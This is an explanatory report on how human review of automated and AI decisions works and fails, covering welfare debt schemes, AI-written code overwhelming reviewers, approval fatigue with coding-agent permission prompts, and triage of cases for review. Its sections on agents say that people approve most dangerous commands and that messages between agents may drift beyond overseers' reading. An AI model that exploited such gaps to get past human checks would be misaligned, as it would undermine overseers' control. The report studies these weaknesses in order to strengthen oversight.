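A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have approved this debt, because the division is correct. She would have needed payslips to find the mistake, but the government no longer had its staff collect them. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

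The EDPS instead describes employees who were formally responsible for validating debts but often processed them without proper review because managers rewarded volume. Both accounts can be true, since the scheme ran for several years and changed along the way, but they suggest different remedies. Giving those employees more time would have helped little unless they also regained the power to collect payroll records or could refuse to use averaging.

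### The person who takes the blame

A reviewer may be held responsible for an error she couldn't have prevented. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. These people instead protect the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it, because the public blames the nearest human operator.

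The EDPS uses a fatal accident in Arizona to show how badly people perform as a last-minute backup. In March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American investigators criticised the driver's distraction, but also found that Uber had done too little to make sure its drivers were paying attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

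Elish's idea is compatible with blaming the driver, who had a clear duty to watch the road and could have braked. It also draws attention to decisions other people made, such as asking one person to sit for hours in a car that almost never required intervention. After an accident, it is much easier to establish what the driver was doing than to divide responsibility among the engineers and managers who designed her job.

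Blaming a reviewer is harder to justify when she has a few seconds per case. If she fails the first three of the four questions, she lacks most of what Crootof and colleagues require before holding someone responsible. Punishing her also does little for the next applicant, because her replacement will work under the same quota.

*Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) describes a California bill that would shield healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. One objection is that a nurse who can never be liable has less reason to check the system's output. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says an organisation shouldn't punish reviewers for mistakes they make when overruling the algorithm, but should still check the quality of their work, and that careless decisions can have consequences.

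### A powerless person can satisfy a weak law

Rules that require a human reviewer can end up protecting the organisation instead of the people it makes decisions about. Schwemer and Koivisto fear that EU law often provides the appearance of oversight without the substance. They criticise Article 14 of the AI Act for expecting almost superhuman abilities from overseers, who are supposed to monitor, interpret and stop systems they may not fully understand. A developer could comply by building a stop button, even though the person beside it might have no realistic way of knowing when to press it.

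American laws vary greatly in what they require of human review. Khan describes a Virginia law that requires human involvement in critical criminal justice decisions but gives little indication of what the person must do. Some bills would excuse a business from disclosing its use of AI if a person has reviewed the document, and Khan warns that even a cursory review could become an "escape clause". In 2026, Washington State passed a law requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. Cigna's denials already had a physician's signature, so unless such a law also specifies what a review involves, an insurer could try to comply with reviews that last 1.2 seconds.

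Governments can also change what counts as meaningful human involvement. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the UK's Data Protection Act that applies to the police and other law-enforcement bodies, now lets a minister decide by regulation whether certain kinds of involvement qualify. A minister could use this power to accept quick approvals or rule them out.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, goes further and argues against relying on oversight rules at all. A less drastic response is to write stricter rules. A California bill that Khan describes would require an employer to gather independent evidence before relying on an algorithm to hire, fire or promote someone. Texas has prohibited using algorithms to deny healthcare benefits. An early version of another California bill would have addressed the fourth question directly by barring companies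 from using performance targets that push workers to accept a model's recommendations. The later version dropped that language.

### Demanding proof of influence

Defenders of human review can reply that a regulator can ask an organisation to show that reviewers change outcomes when they should, instead of accepting a job title as proof. In the ICO's recruitment study, employers had policies telling managers to look at every score, but they could not consistently show how they stopped busy managers from relying too much on those scores.

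Better evidence might include the measures in the ICO's audit toolkit, *Human review*. The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers manageable caseloads and enough independence to challenge decisions, and to log overrides with the reasons for them. It also suggests giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether they notice. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposes a similar test with planted errors, and recommends tracking complaints and how often reviewers reject the algorithm's results.

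No single number is enough to show whether a human sign-off is only a formality. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Like any override rate, this figure could mean either that officers were rubber-stamping or that the system was usually right. Auditors can help to show which by deliberately including wrong assessments. If officers also accepted 19 out of 20 of these, their agreement would mean very little.

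Keeping records can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the system. Regulators want a log of overrides so that they can see whether reviewers have any influence, but Polish job advisers rarely made changes, partly because the system recorded them. An organisation could reduce this effect by also asking for reasons for a random selection of approvals, so that reviewers can't be sure of avoiding an explanation by agreeing with the system. It would also have to show its staff that well-reasoned overrides don't harm their careers.

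Enforcement is slow as well. Drivers complained about Uber in 2020, and the Dutch authority announced its fine in 2026, four years after the period the fine covers. That case was relatively simple, because the authority found no meaningful human involvement in the deactivations. It would be harder to prove that thousands of recorded approvals involved no real review, unless the logs provided evidence as strong as Cigna's.

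According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its 2027 joint enforcement action. If national authorities only ask employers whether a person makes the final decision, most will presumably say yes, as the employers in the ICO's study did. The authorities would learn more by asking how long managers spent on rejected candidates.

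## What happens when AI produces more than people can check?

Reviewers of insurance claims, job applications and social media posts mostly check material produced by people, who can produce only a limited amount in a day. AI weakens that limit. A coding tool can write several hundred lines of code in a minute or two, but a human reviewer still needs about as long as before to work out what the code does.

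Suppose a programmer takes four hours to write a change and a colleague takes half an hour to review it. One full-time reviewer can keep up with eight programmers. If AI cuts the writing time to one hour, the same reviewer can keep up with only two. Reviewing also gets harder, because programmers can usually explain each line of a change they wrote by hand but may not have closely read one they accepted from a tool, so the reviewer may be the first person to do so.

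### Twice as many code changes

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within 12 months. The company measured productivity by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a code change that a developer submits for review, and merging it makes it part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

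By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. AI had written about 90% of them. The number of active developers had grown too, so the company's total rose 3.1 times. The number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times, which left each reviewer with about twice as many requests. Review changed a great deal under this load:

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
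|---|---|---|
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

For every 1,000 pull requests the company used to receive, it now received 3,100. If the table's percentages apply to these totals, people commented on about 650 of the 3,100, up from 390, but about 990 got no human review, up from 110. People did more detailed reviewing than before, but the number of pull requests grew much faster.

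The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Such an approval isn't necessarily token, since the reviewer may have read the change and found nothing wrong, or an AI tool may already have raised the points worth mentioning. But the requests also got longer, so it is hard to believe that reviewers read twice as many with the same care.

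Reviewers don't seem to have approved AI-written code with less scrutiny than other code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Human attention fell because there was so much more code, regardless of who wrote it.

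Careful review was still slower in 2026 than before the surge. Among pull requests that received a human comment, nine in ten were finished within about 63 hours before the surge, about 114 hours at the peak, and 73 hours in 2026. Waiting times across all pull requests fell in 2026, but mainly because more changes skipped careful review.

### What stable revert rates can show

Reverts, which developers use to undo bad changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests when the company reduced human review. They should have become more common if the reduced review had let through many changes that quickly broke the product. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is also a serious point in favour of the company's approach, as much of the human review it gave up may have been catching little that mattered.

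They also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of requests that weren't merged rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is also weak evidence about quality when the review that decides what to merge has become more lenient.

Reverts reflect only the mistakes developers notice, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. Code that works today but that nobody on the team understands won't cause a revert either, though it may make the next change much slower. Reverts per developer also rose by an estimated 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

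Developers also often repair a faulty change with a new one instead of undoing it. Bug fixes per developer rose by an estimated 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues had no access to the company's records of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes dealt with old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. This suggests they were simply busier, although the data couldn't link a particular fix to the change that made it necessary.

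The researchers call their results an upper bound for the industry because the company put no limit on spending on AI tools, had many new projects and had publicly committed to a target. After developers adopted AI, their output rose by about 44% in code projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. AI also didn't account for the whole doubling. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company in the same month, He and colleagues put the gain associated with AI at about 1.46 times. Reviewers had to handle all the extra requests, whatever the cause.

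Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that work on AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by people was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that some very prolific contributors accounted for it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other code.

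*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of popular open-source projects, found that 61% of pull requests written by AI agents had no recorded review, though maintainers may have looked at some of them without leaving a trace. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which counts merged changes, is more reassuring. It found that the typical project merges almost nothing without review, and that the unreviewed share of agents' work has been falling. The results differ partly because the second study gives every project equal weight, while the first pools all the pull requests, so a few projects with very many can dominate the result. Projects that skip reviews seem to do so selectively. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

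### Why curl stopped paying for bug reports

A volunteer project that accepts reports from strangers has less control over how much it receives than a company, which can decide how much code its own developers submit. In 2019, curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet, began paying people who found security flaws in it. Its lead developer announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) that the payments would stop on 31 January 2026.

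A security report used to take some knowledge and effort to write, which discouraged people with nothing to report. Now someone can use a language model to produce a detailed, alarming report about a flaw that doesn't exist, and an expert has to disprove it. Suppose each report takes three hours to check. If one report in five is genuine, the team spends 15 hours for each real flaw. If AI-generated reports bring that down to one in 50, the team spends 150 hours.

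LWN, a news site about free software, quotes Stenberg on the "serious mental toll" of these reports and the time it takes to debunk them. He also complained that many of the people who submitted them tried hard to twist whatever they had found into a critical vulnerability.

He had tried milder rules first, according to LWN's account of a talk he gave. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

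Curl no longer pays for bug reports because, according to the project's notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, bounties give people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith. The project still welcomes valid reports. arXiv's limit on submissions restricts careful authors as much as careless ones, whereas curl's change mainly discourages people hoping for a payment.

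That includes honest researchers who relied on the money, some of whom use AI well. According to Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. Even if the project had been able to enforce a ban on AI-written reports, it would have lost those too.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Coding agents are AI tools that can run commands as well as write code. They often ask the user for permission before acting, so one person may have to make dozens or hundreds of small security decisions a day. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by the AI company Anthropic, describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

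Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests many people click without reading. But most of the requests are for safe, routine commands, so the 97% alone, like an override rate, isn't enough to tell whether users approve out of habit or because the proposals are good.

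Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do examine some of what it proposes. But rejections of plans and commands aren't directly comparable, because a user may reject a safe plan to change its direction and seldom has that reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

Planting an error is a better way to test whether reviewers catch mistakes. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

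Fatigue could explain the decline, but not why testers approved five in six dangerous commands near the start. Some may not have read the requests, and others may not have understood what the commands would do. The testers were working on someone else's code in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting a classifier that blocked 89% of the same commands.

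These figures can be combined if real users behave like the testers. If 100 of 100,000 requests were dangerous, users would reject 3,000 requests, including only about 14 of the 100 dangerous ones. On these assumptions, both explanations of the 97% are right, because 99.9% of the agent's proposals would be safe and users would still miss most of the dangerous ones.

Many users have stopped answering the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and almost half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some commands in advance. In August 2026, Anthropic made its classifier the default for many users. The classifier checks each action, and when it blocks one, the agent is usually left to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user.

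### When agents work together

One person can also supervise several agents. If 20 agents each ask for a decision 12 times an hour, the supervisor has 15 seconds for each one. Interactions between the agents make this staffing problem worse. While the supervisor is reading the first agent's request, a second agent may use the first one's output and pass its own result to a third. If the first agent's output contained a mistake, stopping that agent would no longer undo it.

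*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems can fail. It also warns that messages between agents may drift into forms that people can't easily read. A supervisor would then need longer for each decision while the number of decisions was growing. The report adds that an organisation loses some of its ability to intervene when its agents deal with someone else's, since it can stop only its own. The report offers a framework for thinking about these risks and doesn't measure how often they occur.

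### The conversations before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Human review can end badly for reasons other than too little time. Hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and software selects the few conversations that the company's staff examine for signs of violence. In June 2025, the software selected Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations. In February 2026, according to the Canadian authorities, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself.

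Over several days, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, but management decided against it. OpenAI closed the account.

About two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's review in a letter to Canada's AI minister. After the automated flag, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should tell the police. They concluded that the user had broken the rules. On whether to tell the police, OpenAI did not find "credible and imminent planning". The Republic reported that the company's threshold for going to the police was an imminent and credible risk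 of serious physical harm to others.

People read the conversations, argued about them and took one serious step, so the review was more than token. Nobody knows whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. The threshold made a referral difficult because a person can be dangerous without telling a chatbot whom they intend to attack and when. A reviewer who carefully applies a requirement of imminence will not refer such a person.

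The parties dispute who made the decision. Thirty lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the department responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that department had been involved, and denied that public relations played any part. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that British Columbia has also sued, claiming that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by following its reviewers' advice. No court has yet established what happened. If the plaintiffs are right, the investigators had the time and information to judge the case but lacked the authority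 to act on their judgment.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since apologised for the company not alerting the police. Under OpenAI's new criteria, reviewers can refer a case even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts also help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. She also wrote that work on the new criteria had begun several months earlier, so at least some of it came before the shooting. Changing the criteria doesn't help with earlier cases unless someone reviews them again.

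Van Rootselaar had also opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. The company promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, review the thresholds of its automated systems and set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published that April, describes the current procedure. Trained staff can dismiss a flagged conversation, ban the user or escalate the case to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess risk.

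A lower threshold has drawbacks too. In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai reports that critics objected to the surveillance and warned that armed officers can make a mental health crisis worse, after OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might report users to the police. If one in 200 people who meet the lower threshold would attack someone, the police will investigate 199 others for each attacker they find. Some people will think that worthwhile and others won't, even if they agree on all the facts about the conversations.

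OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges. One referral concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody and denies the accusation. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without the chatbot's replies.

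OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't listed the figures it will publish. A count of referrals would leave out cases like the one in June 2025, which reviewers escalated and the company then decided not to report.

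## How can a limited number of reviewers catch more errors?

OpenAI's staff could examine only the conversations that software picked out for them. Any organisation with more cases than reviewers has to make a similar selection, and the obvious choice is to send people the cases the machine is least sure about. That ignores whether a reviewer would do better, how much harm a mistake would cause and how long the review would take. A rule that includes all of these is to start with the cases that offer the largest expected gain per minute:

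gain per minute = (chance the machine is wrong − chance the reviewer is wrong) × cost of an error ÷ minutes of review

The part in brackets is the expected drop in errors when the reviewer's decision replaces the machine's. A reviewer who approves everything is wrong just as often as the machine, so the gain is zero no matter how doubtful the case is. If a reviewer is wrong more often than the machine, the gain is negative.

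Suppose a benefits office has three cases waiting:

| Case | Machine wrong | Reviewer wrong | Cost of an error | Minutes | Gain | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed living arrangements | 40% | 35% | $1,000 | 10 | $50 | $5 |
| Disability claim | 10% | 2% | $5,000 | 20 | $400 | $20 |
| Possible typing error in income | 20% | 5% | $400 | 2 | $60 | $30 |

A reviewer with 22 minutes should check the typing error and then the disability claim, for a gain of $460. If she instead worked in order of the machine's uncertainty, she would check the living arrangements first, where she is almost as likely to be wrong as the machine, and then the typing error. That would leave too little time for the disability claim, so she would gain only $110.

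The ranking can fail when one case takes up most of the available time. If the reviewer has exactly 20 minutes, she should skip the typing error and use all of them on the disability claim. This problem hardly matters in a queue of hundreds of short cases. A bigger problem is that somebody has to judge how serious each kind of error is, and wrongly refusing a disabled person's claim may be far worse than wrongly paying one.

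### Estimating who is more likely to be wrong

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) applied a simpler version of this rule to the eye photographs doctors use to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They scored each photograph by the doctors' expected error minus the algorithm's, and left the highest-scoring ones to the algorithm.

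Doctors working alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm about 4%. The best division of the work between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%, so automating everything because the algorithm had the better average would have been a mistake. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs but did far worse than its average on a small group. Each photograph it took over also freed a doctor to give a further opinion on a harder one. However, the researchers were recombining opinions the doctors had already given, while a clinic would have to find a good division before it knew the answers.

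Researchers working on *learning to defer* train software to choose which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. The training data contains a person's decision and the correct answer for each case, so the software can learn where people tend to do better than it does. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Mozannar and Sontag treated deciding cases and handing them over as a joint problem in 2020. Software that learns both together can concentrate on the cases it will keep.

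The reviewer's chance of error is often the harder number to estimate. *Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) studied 541,621 reviews by bookkeepers who checked how their company's model had categorised financial transactions. It counted a correction as right if no other reviewer later overturned it. Among bookkeepers who rarely revised their own decisions, one group's corrections survived 99.2% of the time and another's only 5.2%. A gap was inevitable because the study sorted the groups by survival, but a score based on speed and consistency rated the worse group slightly higher. A manager therefore can't identify good reviewers by how decisive they look.

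Handing a case over completely can also waste information the machine has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives the example of a program that uses a patient's vital signs and a doctor who has taken the patient's medical history. In some situations the answer depends on the vital signs and the history together, and choosing between the program and the doctor does no better than chance. A model that receives both kinds of information can be right every time.

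### Confident mistakes

Many systems have no estimate of the reviewer's errors, so they select cases for review by the machine's confidence alone. This works if the machine is well calibrated, so that it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, but wrong answers given with high confidence never reach a reviewer.

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) describes a test in which models predicted whether they would refuse a request and rated their confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its top rating to 85.4% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. But 80% of GPT-5.2's errors also had the top rating, so a reviewer who checked only the lower-rated predictions would have seen just a fifth of its errors. Predicting one's own refusals is an unusual task, so the figure may be quite different for insurance claims.

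Past reviews can help predict which outputs need correction better than the model's own confidence does. Sinha and Pandey trained a separate model to estimate whether a bookkeeper would accept each categorisation. With enough staff to check 20% of transactions, selecting them by raw confidence missed 36.3% of the corrections that bookkeepers had made, while selecting them by the new estimate missed 29.1%. Of the transactions selected by the new estimate, 92.5% needed a correction. These figures imply that bookkeepers corrected about 26% of all transactions. Most of the remaining misses were therefore due to the limit on staff, since even a perfect ranking would have missed about 23% of the corrections.

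Some methods catch more errors largely by sending people more work. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) compares a language model's raw confidence with a more cautious combination of signals. The combination sent about 87% of errors to review, up from about 68% with raw confidence, but it also sent about 79% of all cases, up from between 41% and 49%. A random 79% of cases would have contained about 79% of the errors.

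### The same rule, 11 cases or 492

A threshold can also behave very differently after a small change to the system. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. She tried eight reasonable setups, which differed in choices such as whether the instructions included examples or asked the model to reason first. Their accuracy, measured against labels from human coders, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%.

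Yorke then applied one rule to all eight setups, flagging any answer with a score below 0.99 for human review. The rule flagged 41.0% of answers in one setup (about 492 of 1,200) but only 0.9% (about 11) when the model reasoned step by step. In her default setup, it flagged 36.0% of answers, including about 65% of those that differed from the human labels. With step-by-step reasoning, it caught fewer than 2% of the answers that differed. A public body could change the model's instructions, see the same accuracy as before and not notice that the rule now flagged almost nothing for its reviewers to check.

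Part of this comes from how Yorke extracted the score. When a model reasons before it answers, her procedure may read the score at a point before the final label, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. She tested one task and one fairly old model, and nobody reviewed the flagged answers. The human labels are also judgments, and some may be wrong. The range of 0.9% to 41.0% is a good reason to test a routing rule after every change, but other systems may vary by much more or less.

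Sending people only the questions on which several setups disagreed would also have missed many errors. All eight setups agreed on 908 questions, and their shared answer differed from the human label on 191 of them.

### Auditing what nobody reviews

Triage can leave its own errors undetected. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) studies a system that has to learn from experts' answers how far it can trust each level of machine confidence. The system gets a correct answer only for the cases it sends to an expert, so if its estimate for one level is too optimistic, it stops sending those cases and never receives the evidence that would correct the estimate.

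Saketos and colleagues solve this by starting with a pessimistic estimate, so that experts see more cases until enough answers have come in. The system also weighs the expected harm from a machine error against the harm of lengthening the experts' queue. They assume that the experts are always right and that the machine's accuracy stays constant. In practice, slang changes and fraudsters adapt, so somebody has to keep checking a random sample of the cases that the machine decided alone. The gain-per-minute rule would never choose most of these cases, because it relies on the estimates that the checks are meant to test.

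If auditors check 3,000 random decisions and find no errors, they can set an upper limit of about 0.1% on the true error rate, because a higher rate would produce at least one error in more than 95% of such samples. This limit comes from what statisticians call the rule of three. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*.

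If auditors check 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is at most 0.1%. In a system that makes 10 million decisions, that could still mean 10,000 errors. To lower the limit to 1,000 errors, they would have to check 30,000 decisions without finding an error, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. These limits assume that auditors recognise every error they see. If they miss one in five, the limit from 3,000 decisions rises to 0.125%, or 12,500 errors.

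A low overall error rate can also hide a high one for a small group. If 1% of the decisions concern posts in Greek, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them, and even if auditors find no errors in those 30, the true error rate for Greek could be almost 10%. To measure it more precisely, they have to draw a separate sample of decisions on Greek posts.

### Getting more from each review

Better selection does little good if reviewers approve whatever they are sent. Several working practices could help, though the evidence for them is uneven and they all take time or money.

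Reviewers can record their own decision before they see the machine's. In Agudo and colleagues' experiments on judging defendants, incorrect advice did more damage when participants received it before making their own judgment. But the machine saves no time if reviewers decide every case from scratch. An organisation could instead use this method for a random tenth of its cases and compare the results with the rest to see how much the machine's answers sway reviewers.

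**Seeded test cases** are the most direct way to measure reviewers' attention. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands, testers refused only about one in seven, which an approval rate could not have shown. Results for a single reviewer accumulate slowly. A reviewer who gets three test cases a day sees 60 in 20 working days, and if she catches 70% of them, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to about 80%. Experts also have to write the cases and keep replacing them. Seeding is less certain to make reviewers more attentive, since most attempts to stop people from missing rare targets have had little success.

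If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and work independently, together they miss only 9%. Out of 100 errors, the first reviewer catches 70, and the second catches only 21 more for the same money. A second review therefore makes most sense for very serious mistakes, or once every similar case has had a first review. It does little to catch errors caused by a misunderstanding that both reviewers share.

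If reviewers have to explain overrides but not approvals, approving is easier. Requiring reasons for both would remove that difference, though the case for doing so rests more on reasoning about incentives than on experiments. If each explanation takes two minutes, a reviewer with 150 cases a day would spend five hours writing them. Requiring reasons for a random tenth of cases would cut that to half an hour. Reviewers may still learn to paste in the same sentence every time.

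**Minimum time.** The best evidence for protecting review time comes from the patent examiners who searched less when they had fewer hours per application. Longer reviews are expensive, however. At two minutes per post, the invented platform would need 556 reviewers for its 100,000 daily flags, compared with 139 at 30 seconds. Limiting cases per shift may work better than a timer, because reviewers would then gain nothing by hurrying.

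**Authority to override.** Protecting reviewers from punishment would remove the fear that discouraged Poland's job advisers from overriding the system, but it would also lead to more mistaken overrides. Most judges in the bail study did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The protection is most useful for reviewers who have information the system lacks, and an organisation can still audit their overrides and retrain those who do badly.

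Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, describes an Austrian ruling on whether an organisation's decisions were solely automated. The court gave weight to advisers' training in independent assessment, routine human scrutiny of results, record-keeping, discussions with the people affected and a right to independent review. The court was applying a legal test, so its ruling isn't evidence that these controls reduced errors.

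### Single cases or the whole system?

Evelyn Douek, a law scholar at Stanford, thinks that regulators of online speech pay too much attention to individual decisions. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), she argues that because platforms will inevitably make mistakes, they should decide openly which kinds of error to accept and how many. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she goes further and says that giving users ever more rights to individual review produces "accountability theatre". She thinks the most important decisions come earlier, when a company designs the system.

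On the invented platform, for example, a user can appeal one removal but not the decision to lower the threshold and flag another 300,000 posts a day. A Jotwell review of Douek's article points out that a moderator can restore a post without fixing the faults in training and institutional design. Griffin and Stallman's Verfassungsblog article also cites Douek's warning that even the small share of decisions that users appeal would overload any staff of a practical size.

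Douek proposes annual moderation plans, compliance reports, quality checks and audits, with a government agency to enforce them. Kate Klonick, another law scholar, agrees with much of Douek's account of the problem but disputes the proposed solution in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*. She argues that researchers had been describing moderation as a system for years, and that individual appeals are part of that system. Audits can also turn into theatre, because people who know they are being watched may get better at hiding what they do. She also thinks it is dangerous to let a government agency enforce an undefined standard of "quality" for decisions about speech.

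Klonick is right that individual cases can expose faults in the system. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, overturned more than three-quarters of the first 1,500 platform decisions it ruled on, according to Tech Policy Press' *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. Some of these were defaults, in which the platform hadn't supplied the content, so the figure is weak evidence of how often platforms misjudge posts. But the organisation has since told Courthouse News that it is beginning to see the same moderation failures recur across thousands of disputes. An auditor could use these recurring failures to decide where to sample.

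System-wide oversight overlooks the individuals harmed by mistakes. An audit may correctly report that 99.9% of account suspensions were justified, but the remaining users will still have lost their accounts. Auditors can also miss a harm that nobody thought to measure, which a single complaint might reveal. Case-by-case review misses people who never complain and decisions that affected users don't know about, such as hiding a post without telling its author. Douek's argument is more convincing as advice about where to spend an expert's next hour than as a reason to take away someone's only chance to have a serious mistake corrected.

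### Automating only as much as people can check

If reviewers still can't keep up, an organisation can reduce the number of cases it automates. It can use Naito's inequality to calculate a limit. Suppose a benefits office has ten reviewers, each with 360 productive minutes a day, and a proper review takes 12 minutes. They can review 300 cases a day. If one automated decision in five needs review, the office can safely automate no more than 1,500 decisions a day. Setting aside a tenth of the reviewers' time for random audits lowers the limit to 1,350.

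The office then has to decide what happens when the queue is full. In Saketos and colleagues' model, the system accepts the machine's answer when it can't send another case to the experts. New cases therefore go without human review when the machine is producing the largest number of doubtful ones. The office could make the cases wait instead, but applicants may need the money urgently. It could also let the program approve claims by itself and hold every refusal until a reviewer is free, though some payments would then be made by mistake.

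The case for a limit is much stronger where waiting does little harm. If Michigan had made no more fraud accusations than its staff could investigate, it would have recovered some money later but spared many innocent people. On a platform with many scam posts, the same policy would leave users exposed while the posts waited for review.

Some organisations can restrict what comes in, as arXiv did by limiting submissions and curl did by ending its payments. A benefits office can't turn away eligible applicants to shorten its queue, but a software company has more control over its workload. The company whose developers doubled their code changes could have limited how many unreviewed changes each person had open at once, though it would have lost some of the extra output it wanted.

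## Should a person decide when the machine makes fewer mistakes?

Limiting automated decisions to the number that people can check makes sense only if the checks improve the decisions or serve some other purpose. Meta says its models already make fewer mistakes than its moderators, and in the study of eye photographs the algorithm had a lower average error rate than the doctors. An organisation with such a machine could still have people approve every decision, or it could have them only hear appeals, or only set the rules and audit the results.

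### Does adding a person improve accuracy?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, an AI alone and the two together performed. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

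The result depended heavily on which one that was. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. One team found both patterns using the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI:

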